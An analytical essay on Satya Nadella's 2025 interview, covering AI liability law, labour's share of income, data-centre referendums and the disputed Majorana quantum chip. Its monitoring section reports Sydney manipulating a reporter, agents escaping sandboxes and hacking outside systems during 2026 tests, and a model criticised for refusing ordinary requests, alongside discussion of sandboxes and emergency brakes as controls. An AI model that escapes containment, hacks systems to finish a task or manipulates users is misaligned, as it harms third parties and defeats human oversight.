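A country can be permissive without being a rogue state. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage, mostly for foreign owners who like their terms. But ports elsewhere can inspect and detain those ships, which partly supports Nadella's view. American and European courts could similarly act against a company that sold harmful AI services to Americans or Europeans from abroad. They would have much less power over a developer that did not need foreign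 customers.

### Where liability runs out

Liability applies mostly after harm has occurred, but it can deter a company that expects to pay for the damage. The deterrent weakens when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, as Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a system with a 1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion a year in expected harm.

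In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil (2024) proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have become catastrophes, so that developers would pay in advance for harm that nobody could compensate later. He would also require developers to carry insurance. The punitive damages depend on a smaller accident happening first and on a court being able to estimate how much worse it might have been.

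Lawmakers have also limited an industry's liability when they wanted what it produced. Insurers would not cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear power station, so the US Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957. It capped liability for an accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. If AI really could produce 10% growth, legislators would be under great pressure to offer its developers similar terms.

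A takeoff might also begin without any deployment. Earlier in the interview, Patel mentioned an automated AI researcher that helps its owner build better AI. A laboratory could run one internally with no customer to demand an indemnity, and at first there might be no injured outsider to sue.

Human accountability for AI can also weaken without any change in the law. Nadella expects to work with "millions of agents" that send him notifications and ask for instructions. A manager who approved 50,000 of their decisions in an eight-hour day would have about 0.6 seconds for each, so she would hardly be deciding anything, though she would still be accountable on paper.

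Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. As Nadella would expect, a human was held responsible, although she had not designed the car.

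### "AI did that" in court

Courts and legislators have mostly rejected the excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after flying, and Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission", and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages. Such small-claims rulings do not bind other courts.

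California has since written the principle into law with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", but they may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. When a system finds its own ways to complete a task, that defence can be close to arguing that "AI did that".

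In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output. On 11 February 2025, eight days before the interview appeared, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims can still sue under national law, and a separate directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Europe has therefore not accepted the excuse that Nadella ruled out, though victims will have to prove their case without the help the withdrawn directive would have given them.

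California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that the company's agents carried out in July during a security evaluation. A central claim is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The agents were not working for a customer, so the case shows that a state can take a developer to court over its internal use of AI, although California did so four months after the attack.

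The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might find problems before anyone is harmed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported in early December that the bill was still a discussion draft and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

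Nadella was therefore largely right that societies would refuse the excuse. He was less right that the legal questions needed answers before such systems could go into use, since companies deployed agents widely in 2025 and 2026 while legislators were still arguing about the rules.

### A return on labour

Patel then asked him to suppose the legal problems were solved. Nadella named "another rate limiter", a political one. Democracies need a stable social structure, he said, and "you can't just have a return on capital and no return on labor". He mentioned the economist David Autor and a figure of 60%, which he said "has to be revalued". Work that is highly paid today may become a commodity, he said, and people may come to value other work more, such as that of the person who helps him with physical therapy.

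The 60% most likely refers to labour's share of world income, since Patel had just mentioned wages. Autor is also known for finding, with Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller in *New Frontiers* (2024), that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. That figure would have suited Nadella's argument, because it shows that earlier economies created new kinds of work on a large scale.

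Autor's hopes for the technology are close to Nadella's. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that AI could help people with moderate training take on some of the work of doctors, lawyers and engineers, much as nurse practitioners now diagnose and prescribe. He presented this as something societies could choose to pursue, not as a forecast.

His later work with Neil Thompson, *Expertise* (2025), suggests that revaluation can raise or lower pay. Computers took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, and the expert work that remained paid better but employed fewer people. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their jobs, so more people could do what was left, and pay fell. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would take over the expert part of most office jobs.

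This demand is hard to reconcile with 10% growth. A $100 trillion economy growing at that rate would produce about $259 trillion after ten years, and workers would have to earn $156 trillion of it to keep a 60% share. If machines did everything except the work that people want other people to do, buyers would have to spend about 60% of their income on workers such as therapists and teachers. If total pay rose by 3% a year instead, it would reach only $81 trillion, or 31% of output. Workers would be about a third better off, but the owners of capital would receive most of the gain.

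That outcome would still meet Nadella's literal condition, since he ruled out labour earning no return but did not rule out its share shrinking. Governments could also tax capital and distribute the proceeds. But he wanted people to have "dignity in work" as well as an income, and a government payment would not provide that dignity.

It is also unclear how this limit would slow deployment. A firm that replaces staff with cheaper software gains at once and bears little of the damage to democracy, so voters would have to intervene through elections. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned that voters might lose influence before they could do so. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need their work and taxes, and they would need both less if AI supplied most of the economy's labour.

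Microsoft's own conduct shows that the restraint on a single company is weak. It cut about 9,000 jobs in July 2025, roughly 4% of its staff, after cutting thousands in May and June (Fortune, 2025). In a memo that month, Nadella said that capital spending was at a record and headcount was "relatively unchanged", because the company had also been hiring. The cuts don't prove that AI replaced anyone, but Microsoft was spending far more on capital without employing more people, and no public reaction stopped it.

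By June 2026 Nadella was urging other executives to think about "reorganizing the job" instead of using AI to cut costs, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*. He conceded that this would still involve "a lot of displacement". He suggested a way for companies to use workers and AI together, but didn't explain why they would choose it if replacing the workers were cheaper.

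### Monitoring, scope and sandboxes

Patel also asked how Microsoft would "get it right" if powerful agents turned out to have the wrong aims. He recalled Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot persona, which in February 2023 told a New York Times reporter it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Patel found this funny and rather endearing because a chatbot of that time could do little harm, but the stakes would be higher with future agents that might work for weeks and coordinate with one another.

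Nadella said Microsoft sets aside computing power for work on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. He placed more emphasis on monitoring systems while they run, as companies already monitor ordinary software for cyberattacks and faults. He also wanted to deploy AI where people can govern the scope and scale of what it does, and said developers would have to accept liability.

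Patel pressed Nadella for the minimum assurance he would want before an agent ran a large company. Nadella named two thresholds, giving an AI a physical body and having a guarantee that the agent would stay sandboxed, or confined to an isolated computing environment. Patel pointed out that AI systems could already search the web. Nadella replied that people could still control what an agent writes there, and whether its code disappears after a calculation or goes "out into the world".

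In 2026, several developers' agents reached real outside systems during tests. These incidents weaken the guarantee Nadella wanted, because a sandbox works only if people configure it correctly and the agent finds no way around it. An agent that ran a large company would be even harder to contain because it would need access to email, suppliers and bank accounts, so its permissions would allow some of the most damaging things it could do. Before trusting a sandbox, a company would need evidence that it had contained a capable agent trying to get out, and a way to cut the agent off if the sandbox failed.

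Nadella played down the failures in September 2026. According to *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026), he said an agent that hacks into a system to finish its task is like a database bug that loses data. He said engineers should stop the system and fix the bug, and companies should keep auditable records of what agents do and bring in outside testers.

Stopping is sound advice, but the comparison makes the repair sound easier than it is. Engineers can usually trace a database fault to particular lines of code. In October, Nadella wrote in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that nobody can trace a model's behaviour in this way. He proposed treating models like employees who might make mistakes or be compromised, with controls outside the model on what it can reach and do. His rules included an emergency brake, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake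 for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal is a more developed version of his sandbox, and it no longer relies on the model behaving well. He also kept the 2025 interview's idea of delegated authority, writing that firms cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf.

Nadella has been less patient with limits inside the model. In July 2026 he complained to Microsoft engineers that Anthropic's Fable refused requests "for any random thing" and asked when a creation tool had last been "so editorially controlled" (Tolomia, 2026, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella slammed Anthropic's AI model restrictions*). The two positions are compatible if customers, rather than developers, should decide what an AI may do. But controls outside the model mainly protect the company that sets them, and they don't help when the customer intends harm.

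### Social permission

Discussing dangerous agents in the February 2025 interview, Nadella said that no one could release something harmful into the world "because the social permission for that is not going to be there". At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he applied the phrase to electricity, saying the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to turn scarce energy into tokens unless the tokens improved health, education, public services and business. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) noted that his one real example was a program that writes up a doctor's notes.

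By June, Nadella thought AI companies were damaging their own case. In his view, they could not tell the public that all white-collar jobs were gone, that AI might be a weapon, and that "we will use all the power to build data centers". He said in the interview that Fox Business reported that companies now had to do "the hard work in earning the social permission".

In September, Nadella responded to a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower AI development so that work on safety could catch up. Nadella said AI that is not helping humanity and under human control is "not worth pursuing", and welcomed "deliberate pacing" and evaluators embedded in AI companies, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity* (2026). The next day he told staff that the industry should take as much time over safety as the risks required, or it would lose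 its licence to operate. IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026) reported that he also said local people had to feel the benefits of data centres before Microsoft could expect permission to build them.

Some towns had already voted to restrict or ban data centres. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved restrictions on future ones by about two to one, in what Katzenberger (2026) called the *nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14%, although at least one project there was almost ready for construction, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

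On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned all data centres, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large AI site needs. Activists probably put such measures forward where opposition was already strong, so the results exaggerate national opposition. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

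Candidates also took up the issue. In Texas, the winner of the Senate race had called for ending a data centre tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion, and the incoming governor had demanded a moratorium, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

These votes support Nadella's warning that the industry could lose public consent, but they don't quite fit his explanation at Davos that permission depended on what AI achieved. The voters in Trapnell's account worried about water, electricity, noise and land, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also pointed to anger over utility bills and pollution. A town might object to these even if its data centre were helping to cure cancer. Nadella's September remark about local benefits fits the results better.

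The bans also limit construction in particular places, not the use of AI. People in Monterey Park can still use a chatbot that runs in another state, and a developer can look for a town more willing to allow construction. If enough towns refuse, computing will become scarcer and more expensive, which would slow deployment. But a developer short of computing power could still reserve what it had for its own research, over which customers and local voters have little say.

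## The Majorana chip and the dispute over whether it works

Patel had the new Majorana 1 chip in front of him during the interview, and Nadella presented it as the result of a 30-year effort under three chief executives. Nadella's views on AI markets and law were mostly forecasts, but his claims about the chip were largely about physics. Other scientists could check those claims, and several reject them.

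### Why qubits fail, and how a topological qubit might not

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition of the two, with a weight attached to each. Measuring it gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Fully describing *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ weights, or about a quadrillion for 50 qubits. A quantum computer works on all the weights together, which should make it far faster than any ordinary machine at some problems, such as simulating molecules.

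Superpositions are fragile. Heat or a stray electric field can flip a qubit or scramble the relation between its two parts. Errors occur in good qubits roughly once in a thousand operations, but useful programs would need billions. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit and keep checking them for errors. This is why Nadella expected a million physical qubits to provide only thousands of logical ones.

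Microsoft hopes to start with qubits that make fewer errors. Electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and an unpaired electron normally requires extra energy, which makes it easy to detect. Theory predicts that in the right kind of superconducting wire, the two ends can share an unpaired electron with almost no extra energy. Physicists call the two halves of this shared state Majorana zero modes. The wire can then store information in its parity, meaning whether it holds an even or odd number of electrons. Measuring one end alone does not reveal the parity, so noise that acts in one place should not change it.

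The protection depends on keeping the modes apart. If they overlap in the middle of the wire, the even and odd states differ slightly in energy, and the qubit drifts. The energy difference shrinks roughly as e^(−L/ξ), where L is the length of the wire and ξ is the distance over which each mode fades. This factor is 0.37 when L equals ξ and about 0.00005 when L is ten times ξ.

A qubit needs at least two wires, because an isolated wire cannot be in a superposition of even and odd numbers of electrons. Microsoft joins two wires with a strip of ordinary superconductor to make an H-shaped device called a tetron, which should have a Majorana mode at each of its four tips. If the total number of electrons is even, either both wires have an even number or both have an odd number, and these two states serve as the qubit's 0 and 1.

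### What Nadella claimed and what *Nature* published

Microsoft made the wires in Majorana 1 from indium arsenide, a semiconductor, and aluminium, a superconductor. It cools them to near absolute zero and applies a magnetic field. Reading the parity means distinguishing a billion electrons from a billion and one, for example. To do this, Microsoft connects both ends of a wire to a quantum dot, a tiny device that holds electric charge. An electron can pass between the dot and the wire at either end, and the two routes interfere in a way that depends on the parity. The interference changes how much charge the dot can hold, which researchers detect by bouncing microwaves off the dot.

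Nadella told Patel that Microsoft now had an "existence proof" of Majorana zero modes in a new phase of matter. He called this "the transistor moment of quantum computing" and said Majorana 1 would be the first chip capable of holding a million qubits. The chip held eight at the time. When Patel asked how long it would take to reach a million, Nadella said Microsoft would first build a fault-tolerant computer, one that corrects errors faster than they build up, in "maybe '27, '28, '29". He did not say how many qubits that machine would have.

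The *Nature* paper published the same day was about a single wire, not a qubit. Microsoft's team showed that it could read the wire's parity in one attempt, with an error probability of 1%, and that the parity flipped about once a millisecond. The team acknowledged that these measurements could not by themselves establish that the states were topological. The journal's editors wrote in the published peer review file that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes" and that they were publishing the paper for its device design.

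So the paper did not contain Nadella's existence proof. Microsoft's case rested on newer data, which it had shown to specialists at a private meeting that week. Chetan Nayak, who leads the company's quantum hardware work, presented the findings to the American Physical Society in March 2025. Physicists there doubted Microsoft's method for identifying Majorana modes, according to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Defends Topological Qubit Claims at APS Meeting Amid Skepticism* (2025).

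### Two lifetimes

Microsoft published results from a complete tetron in July 2025. A working qubit needs two kinds of measurement. A Z measurement gives the parity of one wire, which distinguishes 0 from 1. An X measurement gives the joint parity of two modes at the same end of the H, one from each wire, which distinguishes two different superpositions of 0 and 1. A qubit with a definite Z value has no definite X value, and vice versa. If only the Z value lasts, the device can store a 0 or a 1, as ordinary computer memory does, but it loses its superpositions.

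In *Distinct Lifetimes for X and Z Loop Measurements in a Majorana Tetron Device* (2025), the Microsoft Quantum team reported that the Z value lasted 12.4 milliseconds on average and the X value 14.5 microseconds, about 850 times shorter. Repeating a measurement gave a different answer 0.5% of the time for Z and 16% of the time for X. The short lifetime explains much of the X error, because each X measurement took two microseconds and a state that lasts 14.5 microseconds on average has about a one in eight chance of flipping in that time.

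The team thought that stray unpaired electrons from outside limited the Z lifetime, and that overlap between the Majorana modes limited the X lifetime. By Microsoft's own account, the protection that justifies the approach was still weak. The team estimated that a fault-tolerant computer would need wires about ten times as long as the distance over which the modes fade, and that the wires in its current devices were only slightly longer than that distance.

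The July paper was also more cautious than the February announcement. In February, Microsoft said it had performed "two orthogonal Pauli measurements, Z and X", meaning that measuring one scrambles the other. In July, its researchers listed confirming that effect as their next step. They also said they could not rule out non-topological explanations, although these would require finely tuned conditions.

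In June 2026 Microsoft unveiled Majorana 2, which uses lead instead of aluminium. Electron pairs in lead are harder to break, so radiation that gets through the shielding should create fewer stray electrons. In *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (2026), the Microsoft Quantum team reported a Z lifetime of 22 seconds, based on 324 intervals between flips, all on one wire of one tetron. The team did not report an X lifetime, but suggested that it could be more than ten times longer than before.

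That projection seems to have been about right. *Proposing one-sided tetrons as topological qubits for Majorana-based quantum computation* (Stanescu and Tewari, 2026) cites an unpublished X lifetime of about 180 microseconds for the lead device.

| Device | Z lifetime | X lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Single aluminium wire, February 2025 | about 1 millisecond | none, since X needs two wires |
| Aluminium tetron, July 2025 | 12.4 milliseconds | 14.5 microseconds |
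| Lead tetron, June 2026 | 22 seconds | about 180 microseconds (unpublished) |

Lead therefore lengthened the Z lifetime nearly 1,800-fold but the X lifetime only about twelvefold. Stanescu and Tewari think the likely cause is that the Majorana modes still overlap substantially, because disorder in the wires spreads them out. Microsoft's June measurements put the energy difference due to overlap below about one microelectronvolt, the smallest it could detect. But Stanescu and Tewari calculate that a difference a tenth that size would noticeably rotate an idle X state in about three nanoseconds, so the measurements were too coarse to rule out the problem. They propose connecting four wires at one end, which they expect to reduce the overlap as much as doubling the wires' length would.

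The X lifetime may also make the device look better than it is. In October 2026, Laubscher, Sau and Das Sarma argued in *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron* that the measuring dot can itself stabilize the qubit. Connecting the dot creates an energy gap between the two X states, which makes slow electrical noise less likely to flip them. This protection disappears when the dot is disconnected, as it must be for parts of a computation. In their model, a qubit whose X value lasts a few microseconds under measurement keeps a superposition for only tens of nanoseconds when it is not being measured.

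These figures depend on how much noise the model assumes, and cleaner wires would improve them. But Microsoft's operations take about a microsecond, so a qubit like the one in the model would lose its superposition long before the next operation finished, even with a Z lifetime of 22 seconds.

### The test for suitable wires

Much of the dispute concerns the topological gap protocol, the procedure Microsoft uses to decide whether a wire is in the topological phase. Researchers vary the magnetic field and a control voltage while measuring how easily current flows into each end of the wire and from one end to the other. They look for a state at zero energy at both ends, and for signs that the energy gap in the middle of the wire closes and then reopens as the field rises. A wire passes if both appear in the same range of settings. In a 2023 paper, Microsoft estimated the chance of a wire passing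 without being topological at less than 8%.

Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, reran Microsoft's public code on its public data. His *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* (2025) showed that the result can depend on how much data the researchers include. One device passed when he included data for magnetic fields from 1.4 to 2.8 tesla and failed when he included only 1.8 to 2.8 tesla, although both ranges contained the supposedly topological region at about 2 tesla.

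This happens because the code treats end-to-end conductance as zero when it is below 5% of the highest value in the data. Suppose the highest value is 100 units and the reading in the middle of the supposed gap is 4. The cutoff is 5, so the code counts the reading as zero and finds a gap. If a narrower range leaves out the peak and the highest remaining value is 60, the cutoff falls to 3, so the code no longer counts the same reading as zero and finds no gap.

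Legg also found that Microsoft had used one version of the code on its experiments and another on the simulations behind the 8% figure. When he applied the experimental version to the simulations, some ordinary wires passed. Microsoft had loosened its definition of "topological" so far that 37.7% of the simulated settings met it.

Microsoft replied in April 2025 with *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)*, which rejected Legg's claim that unpublished data from the *Nature* device showed high disorder and no clear gap. Microsoft said that the protocol had found a gap, that the parity readings were inconsistent with a gapless wire, and that separate measurements had shown low disorder. The first point assumes that the protocol works, which Legg disputes. The other two carry more weight because they don't depend on the protocol.

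On 24 June 2026, three weeks after the Majorana 2 paper, *Nature* published *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, Legg's critique of the February 2025 paper. Legg analysed conductance data that the original paper left out. He also reported programming mistakes, including places where the code used a value's position in a list instead of the value itself. According to Hackaday's *Microsoft's Topological Quantum Computing Claims Once Again In Question*, correcting these mistakes gave entirely different results from the same measurements.

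In a reply published alongside the critique, Microsoft defended the protocol as a useful tool for tuning devices. It also argued that its measurements justify its claim to a topological qubit, as reported by Howlett (2026) in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*. But if the protocol only finds settings at which a device behaves well, passing it is not evidence of Majorana modes. That evidence would have to come from the parity measurements, which Microsoft's own researchers have said cannot exclude other explanations.

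Nayak told Howlett that the company stands by its results and that success will be "the delivery of a scalable quantum computer". He also pointed to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which advanced Microsoft to the final phase of its quantum benchmarking programme after reviewing public results and private ones that the critics have not seen. This is real support for Microsoft, but outsiders cannot check the private data, and DARPA is judging whether Microsoft could plausibly build a useful machine, not whether it has already made a topological qubit.

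Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Howlett that the *Nature* paper had "no scientific value" and probably needed to be retracted. A Microsoft-backed group at Delft had reported strong evidence of Majorana modes in *Nature* in 2018. The group retracted that paper in 2021 after Frolov and a colleague, Vincent Mourik, showed that it left out data that weakened the case. *Nature* retracted a related 2017 paper in 2022.

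When Microsoft launched Majorana 2, Frolov noted that its July 2025 paper had still not appeared in a journal, and took this as a sign that leading journals had rejected it. Legg objected that the new data came from a single device, and said, "You can see something amazing in one device and never see it again" (Scientific American's *Microsoft’s new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem*). The retractions and the delay are reasons to want independent checks, but weak evidence about the new device. Legg's objection is more serious, because Microsoft's plan requires it to make the same qubit a million times.

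### Can the signal reveal a Majorana mode?

Disorder can create ordinary low-energy states that also hold an unpaired electron and look much like Majorana modes. A qubit made from such states might respond to parity readout, but local noise could disturb it, and making the wires longer would not necessarily protect it. Several theorists have therefore asked what can be inferred from the quantum dot's response.

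One group recently showed that a wire with no superconductivity can produce a similar signal. Roy, Sau and Tewari (2026), in *Distinguishing Quantum Capacitance Signatures of a Topological Majorana Wire*, found a way to tell the two apart. In the ordinary wire, the even and odd signals come from two energy levels about 33 microelectronvolts apart, so the resemblance appears only when the dot's energy is tuned to a narrow range between them. In a topological wire, the two signals are only about 5 microelectronvolts apart and persist over a much wider range. Since Microsoft saw its signal at many settings of the dot, Roy and colleagues conclude that a wire without superconductivity cannot explain it.

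That supports Microsoft only to a limited extent, because disordered wires that do superconduct could still explain its signals. Laubscher and colleagues note that models of overlapping Majorana modes in such wires produce signals with some similarities to Microsoft's.

In *Assessing Majorana states and qubits through quantum capacitance* (2026), Dourado, Aguado and colleagues proposed a more informative measurement and tested it on models of short chains of quantum dots. Researchers would connect an extra dot to one end of the device and record its response in the even and odd states. If the modes are well separated, the two responses peak at the same dot energy and reach the same height. A gap between the peaks shows that the even and odd states differ in energy, and a difference in height shows that the modes overlap. Microsoft measured the gap between the peaks in its lead device, and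 its researchers noted that the shape of the peaks could in principle reveal more.

A direct test of the qubit would measure Z, then X, then Z again in quick succession. In a working qubit, the X measurement erases the earlier Z value, so the second Z result should match the first only half the time. Neither of Microsoft's tetron papers reports this experiment. After that test, the company plans to entangle two qubits and carry out "braiding", a sequence of measurements that has the same effect as moving Majorana modes around each other. Ordinary states should not reproduce the results.

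These missing steps make Nadella's comparison with the transistor premature. The first transistor amplified an electrical signal in 1947, as its inventors intended. Microsoft has published evidence that it can read two kinds of parity, but no evidence that the two together behave as a qubit.

They also make the schedule hard to believe. With Majorana 2, Microsoft said it was speeding up its plans and aimed to demonstrate "scalable, practical quantum computing" by 2029, the latest of the three years Nadella had named in 2025. Within about three years, Microsoft would have to greatly lengthen the X lifetime, show that its qubits work together, and then manufacture them in large numbers. Legg told Howlett that the company could not credibly sell the 2029 date "when the underlying physics is not there".

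### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Nadella thought quantum computers would suit problems in fields such as chemistry, physics and biology, but he did not expect them to replace ordinary computers. He had in mind problems that need little data but have an enormous number of possible states. The electrons in a molecule, for example, influence one another, so the number of weights needed to describe them grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as it does with the number of qubits. Ordinary computers have to approximate, and for some materials and catalysts the approximations are poor.

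Nadella described quantum computing as "a simulator of nature" and AI as an emulator of the simulator. A quantum computer would accurately calculate the properties of selected molecules, and an AI model would learn from the results to predict the properties of similar molecules much faster. If each calculation took an hour, one machine could produce 10,000 examples in about 14 months. A model trained on them might screen millions of candidates, and researchers could check the most promising ones on the quantum computer or in a laboratory. Microsoft already does something like this with conventional supercomputers, and Nadella hoped to replace some of them with quantum machines.

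The plan serves a goal Microsoft announced in 2023, to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Research would have to go ten times as fast, and better calculations could speed up only part of it. Chemists would still have to make the new compounds, engineers would have to work out how to manufacture them, and medicines would need clinical trials. If calculation takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed.

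Little of this depends on Majorana modes. AI models can learn from conventional simulations today, and any sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could supply better data. Nadella said that Microsoft was also working with companies that build qubits from atoms and ions, and that its software had helped produce 24 logical qubits on such machines. The disputed physics matters for his claim that a million Majorana qubits could fit on a chip small enough to hold in one hand, and for his hope that Microsoft could use them to build its own fault-tolerant computer by 2029. If the Majorana approach fails, Microsoft could still pursue the chemistry on a partner's hardware, but it would lose the advantage in size and reliability that Nadella said a computer of useful scale would need.
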